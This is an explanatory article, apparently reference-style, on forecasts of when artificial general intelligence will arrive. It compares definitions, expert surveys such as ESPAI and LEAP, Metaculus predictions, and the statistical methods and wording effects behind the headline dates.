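# Is artificial general intelligence near? The evidence, and how expert forecasts have shifted

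## What AGI means and how to read a forecast of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether such a system can be built, and in the last few years they have argued mostly about when. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they often mean different things by AGI.

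As of late 2026, views on when AGI will arrive fall into roughly four camps. Some say it is already here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so in September after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares his remark with the tests researchers have proposed. Others expect AGI within a few years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects it in two to three, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. A third group expects it around the middle of the century. The median answer among AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050. The fourth group thinks current methods cannot reach AGI. One argument for this view, which Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness gave to Musser in *AI labs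 are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows.

Definitions account for part of this spread, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. The report adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very different views. Clarifying definitions therefore removes the disagreements that are only about words, but it will not end the dispute.

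### Models, agents and benchmarks

In this field, a *model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training means running the program on a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. The present dispute centres on large language models, which companies first train to predict the next word in a passage of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser he thinks this task is special because predicting well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a program that has learned both can handle requests nobody trained it for. On this view, AGI arrived with the early language models and has been improving since.

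A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human help. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again. A reasoning model can also be used as an agent.

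A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. When the top models score near the maximum, the benchmark is *saturated*, and researchers can no longer use it to tell a better model from a slightly worse one. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release. Scores also depend on the software around the model. The AGI Society lists two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize cautions that even a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

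### Five definitions side by side

Anyone forecasting AGI has to define at least how wide a range of tasks the machine must handle and how well it must do them. Breadth and skill are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, and the first large language models were, as Musser puts it, general and barely articulate. Forecasters also have to decide whether physical work counts, whether cost matters, and what event would mark AGI's arrival.

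The oldest wording still in regular use comes from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines, working without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. *Full automation of labour* exists when every occupation is automatable by the same standard. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept both wordings in a later round of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

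Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probability forecasts, takes a different route. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, put a question to the site with four concrete conditions, and the full wording also appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another prediction site. A single unified system has to meet all four:

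- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges, who exchange text, images and audio with it, are trying hard to unmask it.
- Connected to suitable robot hardware, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a large question-and-answer test covering many academic fields, with no field below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

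The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction). Its definition is about professional work. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the word AGI in its own modelling because people define it differently. The main milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates this as a choice that could in principle be observed: the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

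| Definition | Range of work | Level and cost | What marks its arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, physical ones included | Better and cheaper than human workers | Machines could do it, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Machines could be built for every occupation |
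| Metaculus's four conditions | Conversation, model-car assembly, academic questions, programming problems | Set pass marks; no limit on cost | A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a committee vote |
| LEAP's test | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, at no more than five times the human cost | Such a system is on sale, and most of the panel agree that it is AGI |
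| Automated coder | Software engineering at a leading AI company | Good enough to replace the entire staff | The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI |

The automated coder is the narrowest of the five and could well come first. It covers one occupation, done entirely on a computer, and requires no ability in law, medicine or plumbing. The AI Futures Project places several milestones after it, ending with systems that are far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

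Metaculus's conditions are harder to rank by difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice charity, considers them too strict because they include assembling a model car. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do most office work might still fail at that task. The review also considers them too loose, because they don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Whether AI meets Metaculus's conditions before or after LEAP's test depends largely on how fast robots improve.

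LEAP's test is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, tolerates failure on a tenth of the tasks and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. But it covers every office occupation, so the test isn't met if even one of them can't be automated. HLMI includes nearly everything in LEAP's test and adds the physical tasks, the last tenth and a lower cost, so a consistent forecaster cannot expect HLMI to come much earlier. The same person could therefore forecast an automated coder before 2030 and HLMI in the 2040s without contradiction.

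The combined forecast from respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, even though the two should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years. Perhaps people thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or perhaps they took full automation to mean that employers had installed the machines, despite being told otherwise. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment. They also quote a much weaker definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person, so a reader has to check which definition a writer is using.

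OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work or how much counts as "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with memory among the weakest areas. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and covers any AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

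That last definition raises a further problem, which Sarma and colleagues handle by separating three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products built on it come into wide use, and society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so the delay for AI should be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

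### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The single year in a headline is usually the *median*, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The *quartiles* show how wide the spread is. The lower quartile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance, and the upper quartile is the date by which they see a 75% chance.

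In October 2025, the page of a companion Metaculus question by the user Anthony (2020) showed a median forecast of June 2033 for the site's four-condition question, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. Reporting this as "forecasters expect AGI in 2033" leaves out most of the forecast, which also gives a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives within about three years and a one-in-four chance that nothing meets the conditions for about two decades. The forecast is also lopsided, with the upper quartile twelve years after the median and the lower quartile less than five years before it. Forecasts of AGI commonly have this shape because the arrival date cannot be in the past but has no upper limit.

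A group's median forecast is usually the middle answer, with half the members naming an earlier year and half a later one. Grace and colleagues instead estimated a probability curve for each respondent, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. The shaded band on their graph shows how precisely they know the average view. They warn that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

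Many forecasts are *conditional*, meaning that they hold only if something else is true. LEAP's 2050 is a good case to work through. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A further question asked when, supposing that this happens at all, and the answers had a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the plain probability for any of these years one multiplies by 0.8:

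- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The year with even odds therefore lies between 2050 and 2065, somewhere in the late 2050s, and not at 2050. (The calculation is rough, because each input is the middle answer to its own question and the same expert need not have given all of them.)

Forecasts also depend on other kinds of conditions that are easier to miss. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project said in its mid-2026 update that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing development. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who agrees with every technical judgement in these forecasts, but thinks a war, a financial crash or a treaty is reasonably likely to slow development, should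 expect later dates than the forecasts give.

It also matters whether forecasts are compared by calendar year or by "years from now". Suppose a forecaster says in 1970 that AGI is 20 years away, which means 1990. In 1990, encouraged by the latest work, the forecaster says 20 years again, which now means 2010. In 2010 the forecast is still 20 years, which means 2030. Each statement may sound reasonable on the day, but the date has slipped by 40 years in 40 years, and on the forecaster's own account AGI is no closer than at the start. Someone who had predicted 2030 all along would have said 60 years in 1970, 40 in 1990 and 20 in 2010.

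Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were writing, though the set of predictions was small. Individual records vary. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, 22 years ahead, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, 41 years ahead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by 2028 since 2001. A forecast with a fixed date may still be wrong, but it can be checked when the date arrives.

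The surveys show why it helps to convert each wait into a calendar date. In the 2016 survey, the forecast for full automation was 122 years away, or 2138. For HLMI, the combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38 mostly because time had passed. Between 2022 and 2023 the wait fell by another 14 years, from 38 to 24. Only one of those years was due to the passage of time, and the other 13 came from the forecast moving from 2060 to 2047.

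### Where the "science fiction" charge comes from

People who don't take AGI seriously often call it science fiction, and the idea was common in fiction long before it was common in engineering. Musser recalls that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, goes into operation in January 1992, and that Skynet, the enemy in the early *Terminator* films, becomes a new order of intelligence in August 1997. Fiction and research were close at the time. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, advised on HAL so that the machine would match what researchers then expected, and in 1967 he said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

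Minsky's colleagues made similar promises. Herbert Simon joined in a 1958 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and in 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies pressed them for useful applications instead. Japan's Fifth Generation project revived hopes in the early 1980s with a ten-year plan whose goals included casual conversation with a computer, but it missed them. Confidence collapsed again at the end of the 1980s. The researcher Ben Goertzel, who later helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

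80,000 Hours rejects the charge, arguing that AGI before 2030 is now within the range of expert opinion, even though many experts disagree. This fairly answers the claim that only novelists and enthusiasts take the idea seriously. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about broken promises, because Simon and Minsky were also leading experts.

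## Surveys of AI researchers

Simon and Minsky spoke only for themselves, and bold predictions get quoted more than cautious ones. Surveys avoid both problems by asking many researchers at once. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants estimated when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty of them said this was more than 50 years away, and another 50 said it would never happen.

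For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), on their weaker definition, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Only seven people chose "never" for the 50% mark.

The 2040 figure depends a good deal on who replied. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The AGI conference attendees, who were committed to general intelligence as a research goal, sent 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050.

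### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most writers now cite a different series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. Her team invites anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost identical questions to researchers from the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to around 20,000 researchers.

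| Survey | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 (weaker definition) | Not asked |
| 2016 survey | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nearly all of the change in the HLMI forecast came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, because authors from the two original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample and answered much as the others did. Grace and colleagues also found that the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), based on the respondents who had named a year for each probability.

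Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents in 2023 placed 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey later than respondents in 2016 had, but placed HLMI 14 years earlier. Respondents' dates for HLMI seem to depend only loosely on their dates for the tasks a machine would have to do along the way, and more on a general impression of how the field is going.

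Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted on 31 October 2025, she still listed its results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still citing the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The 13-year shift therefore comes from only two surveys, which alone can't show whether researchers changed their minds lastingly or were reacting to one startling product.

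### How thousands of answers become one curve

The year 2047 comes out of a calculation, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran it on the 2023 data with different choices along the way. The published version works like this:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These make three points on a graph with time along the bottom and probability up the side.
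2. A program draws a smooth curve near the three points. The curve belongs to the *gamma* family, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%, quickly or slowly. The program picks the curve with the smallest total of squared misses, (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)², where each p is the respondent's probability and each q is the height of the curve at the same date.
3. For every future year, the program averages the heights of all the curves. With N respondents, the group's probability for year t is F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

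Step 2 distorts some answers because two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. When the fit is poor, the program tends to match two points and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This made little difference to the group result, since the errors mostly cancel out across so many people.

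The averaging in step 3 matters much more. Suppose five respondents put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 95%. The average is 36%, but the middle answer is 10%. The real answers for 2040 and 2060 are similarly lopsided, with a large majority of respondents giving full automation a very low chance and a minority giving it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average in between describes hardly anyone's opinion.

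Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. The median estimate for when full automation would be 50% likely was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski's preferred summary takes the median at each date and combines the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. Much of the gap at the 50% mark comes from including the full-automation answers. Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians improve on averages, and his main recommendation is that people stop quoting a single year. The chart in his report shows that a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

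### The same question in different words

Half the respondents had to say in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (*fixed probabilities*). The other half had to give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 50 for full automation (*fixed years*). The fixed-years version has produced later forecasts in every round, though both versions would produce the same curve if people had settled beliefs about the future. In 2023, the fixed-years version put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2057 (34 years away) and the fixed-probabilities version put it in 2040 (17 years away), a difference due entirely to the format of the question.

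The wording of the question also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. When asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But when other respondents were asked in which year the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

Despite this problem, the surveys show that researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, whichever way they were asked. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined wait in 2022. It is much less clear when researchers expect HLMI to arrive.

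A bigger discrepancy appears when "every task" becomes "every occupation". Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed answers show it before any curve-fitting. These are the median answers from 2023:

| What respondents had to give | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
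| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents were randomly assigned their questions, so the gap can't be explained by more cautious people getting the question about occupations. The gap has also exceeded sixty years in all three rounds, so it isn't a fluke.

The forecasts for one job show the inconsistency more clearly. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2043. The median answer to the fixed-years HLMI question was 30% for the same year. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do an AI researcher's tasks, so HLMI cannot be more likely than AI that can do that one job.

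Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and full automation are the same event, the gap between the two forecasts is an effect of wording, and that such effects are a reason to doubt that even the group's answer to any one question is accurate. They also note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the question about full automation had first answered questions about automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

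The assumption about disruption looks too weak to explain a seventy-year gap, since respondents would have to think it very likely that some disaster will hold science back for decades. The warm-up questions are a more promising explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will have that job in mind when asked about *all* jobs, whereas someone asked about "every task" without the warm-up may picture typical tasks. The team could test this by asking the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, for reasons unrelated to ability, or may not have thought very hard. The instructions ruled out jobs kept for such reasons, so the priesthood explanation also requires some inattention.

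Grace and colleagues derived a third forecast indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This modestly supports the earlier date because respondents were judging work they know at first hand, though they could misjudge the remaining distance just as easily as the date.

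Adamczewski found that other writers report the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the date for full automation. Quoting only one date hides the inconsistency between the two.

### Surveys that give no date

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers about the method of reaching AGI instead of its timing. The panel received 475 responses, and 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" (using larger models, more data and more computing power) would yield AGI.

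The question did not mention a date, though people who think AGI is far off often cite this result. A researcher who thinks that one new idea is missing, and that somebody will find it by 2029, belongs with the 76%, while one who thinks scaling will work, but only after thirty years of building chips and power stations, does not. "Current approaches" is also vague. Two people who agree on every technical point could disagree about whether the extra training behind reasoning models is scaling or something new. The 76% figure measures researchers' confidence in one route to AGI, and whether their doubts are sound depends on arguments about scaling that a survey cannot settle.

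Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey also gives some evidence of how well researchers judge which methods will work. They asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came top with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine separate modules for functions such as memory and planning) and algorithms from neuroscience, with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Only a minority chose each of these last three, which mattered most in the following decade. Today's language models are neural networks trained on very large datasets with very fast hardware. The sample was small and included many philosophers, so this doesn't show that the AAAI's respondents are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a majority view about methods as a forecast.

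Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower speed, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% a faster one. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison. If opinion has moved as far as these results suggest, one cause could be that researchers expect artificial general intelligence sooner, but they might also want a slowdown because of harm that existing systems already do.

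### How far to trust the answers

Only 15% of the people invited to take the 2023 ESPAI survey responded, and their views may differ from those of the people who didn't, because people excited or frightened by AGI may be more likely to respond. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents $50 and sending many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few people quit after seeing what the survey was about. AI Impacts compares the 15% with a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which had a 4% response rate.

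The team also looked up the people who had not replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who took part expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Self-selection probably distorts the dates only a little, and certainly less than the wording of the questions does.

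The respondents' expertise is a harder problem. As 80,000 Hours argues, someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being skilled at judging trends across the field. In the 2023 survey, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably cite this figure as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most respondents were giving their views on a subject they had not thought about at length.

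Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not forecasting experts, but argue that the average of many guesses can be quite accurate even when most of them are poor. This holds when errors are independent, because early guesses then cancel out late ones, but not when everyone makes the same mistake. AI researchers may share mistakes because they read the same papers and are surprised by the same products. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs from a specification around 2027. A year later they said 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks AI may already have been able to do it in 2023. Their dates for milestones in mathematics were too late by much more.

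Recent forecasts from other sources have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the 18 months up to October and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they came closer than superforecasters did. Underestimating progress over a few years does not prove that the long-range dates are also too late. AI might automate the early tasks quickly and the last few slowly, in which case the full-automation forecasts would look more accurate with time. But little in the record so far suggests that researchers as a group overestimate the pace of AI progress.

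Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a guess by thousands of people who know the technology is better than one that nobody states openly. Recent guesses are more useful, but surveys are slow. The 2022 round closed in early August, less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 round closed in October 2023, its results came out in January 2024, and the journal version followed in October 2025. The 2047 figure comes from researchers who had seen ChatGPT, but they answered about a year before the first widely available reasoning models came out.

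## Forecasting panels and prediction sites

Forecasting panels and prediction sites ask the same question repeatedly, decide in advance what will count as a yes, and score people once the outcome is clear. Some choose members for their forecasting record as well as their knowledge of AI. Each ESPAI survey, by contrast, goes out to thousands of researchers, and nobody grades their individual answers.

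A question's *resolution rule* decides its outcome, and a strict rule means that everyone is graded on the same thing. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's members estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many newspaper readers would have counted this, but the institute did not, because Anthropic had already released the models.

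Scoring rewards people for stating what they believe. Under a common rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but states *f* should expect a penalty of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p. For someone who believes the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

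These methods have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds had forecast, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Those forecasts were made hours to years in advance, whereas AGI forecasts often cover decades and none has been scored yet.

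### Metaculus

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus for its four-condition AGI question was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded the largest jump, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and noted that both dates were two years later than a year before. A copy of the question page that the Longterm Wiki took on 26 February shows April 2033, and another that it had stored by early April shows August 2032.

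| When | Median date for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| By early April 2026 | August 2032 | 6 |

The jump of about 26 years coincides with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The ESPAI forecast for HLMI fell sharply over much the same period. But the Metaculus date had already come forward by about 13 years between 2020 and 2022, when few people outside the field had used a language model. Since 2023 the date has stayed within two years of where it stood just after ChatGPT's release.

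The people answering the Metaculus question also changed over this time. Anyone can join the site, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer this question are unusually interested in AI. If many enthusiasts joined after ChatGPT's release, the median could have moved without anybody changing their mind. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people had answered by 2022, and 250 of them expected AGI before October 2031. If three-quarters of the newcomers also expected it by then, another 1,000 people would have to join to bring the median to that date. About 1,800 people had answered by February 2026, so an influx that large is possible over several years but would be surprising within one. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so a smaller influx could be enough.

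Newcomers may have made the Metaculus jump bigger, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because many people did revise their views. Groups with steadier membership also moved toward earlier dates. Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters, placed AGI considerably earlier in 2023 than it had in 2022, and by then gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 on the Metaculus definition. The ESPAI researchers from the two original conferences also shifted toward earlier dates.

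The two-year delay during 2025 could come largely from the passage of time rather than a loss of confidence. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster saw a 10% chance of AGI within a year and a 50% chance by 2031. A year later AGI has not arrived, so the forecaster has to spread that 10% over the remaining dates. The new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 55%, which is the lost 10% plus half of the other 90%. If the old forecast rose by two or three percentage points a year after 2031, as the long upper tail of the October 2025 forecast suggests, the median moves to about 2033 without any disappointing news.

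Forecast dates also depend on the question asked. In June 2026 the median for Anthony's easier companion question, about "weakly general" AI, was June 2028, about four years before the last date above. Manifold users bet on whether AGI will arrive before each of the coming years, under a much looser rule that the system must in theory be able to do any intellectual task a person can. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, suggests that such differences in the rules may explain why their dates differ.

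### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP deals with the changing crowd by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry members, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

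The first three rounds, or *waves*, showed no pattern of sceptical economists and optimistic company staff. The institute compared the professional groups' forecasts question by question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20.

The experts do disagree, however, and each of them is also unsure. Murphy and colleagues separate the two by splitting the total spread of the forecasts:

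total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Roughly half of the spread in forecast dates comes from experts disagreeing about the central forecast, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who relies only on the most convincing expert will therefore still face a wide range of dates.

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The first section estimated that the experts' overall forecast reaches 50% in the late 2050s. More exactly, this happens when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional forecast is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them reaches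 62.5% halfway, in mid-2057.

Multiplying group medians is only a shortcut, and an example with three experts shows how far it can miss:

| Expert | Chance that AGI is agreed before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 30%. On LEAP's figures, a ten-percentage-point gap would move the date by about seven years. Multiplying the medians is exact when the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. Those views seem to go together naturally, so 2057 is probably about right.

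It is also not entirely clear which milestone the panellists were forecasting. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard, but a footnote requires AI to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks and omits the limit on cost. If some panellists used the footnote's definition, their dates are for a harder milestone.

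The median date for AGI among LEAP's experts is about 25 years later than among Metaculus users. It is also later than the 2047 that ESPAI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. One possible reason is that LEAP's definition refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", since asking about occupations instead of tasks pushed answers back by decades in the ESPAI surveys. Another may be that ESPAI averages its respondents' curves, while LEAP reports medians.

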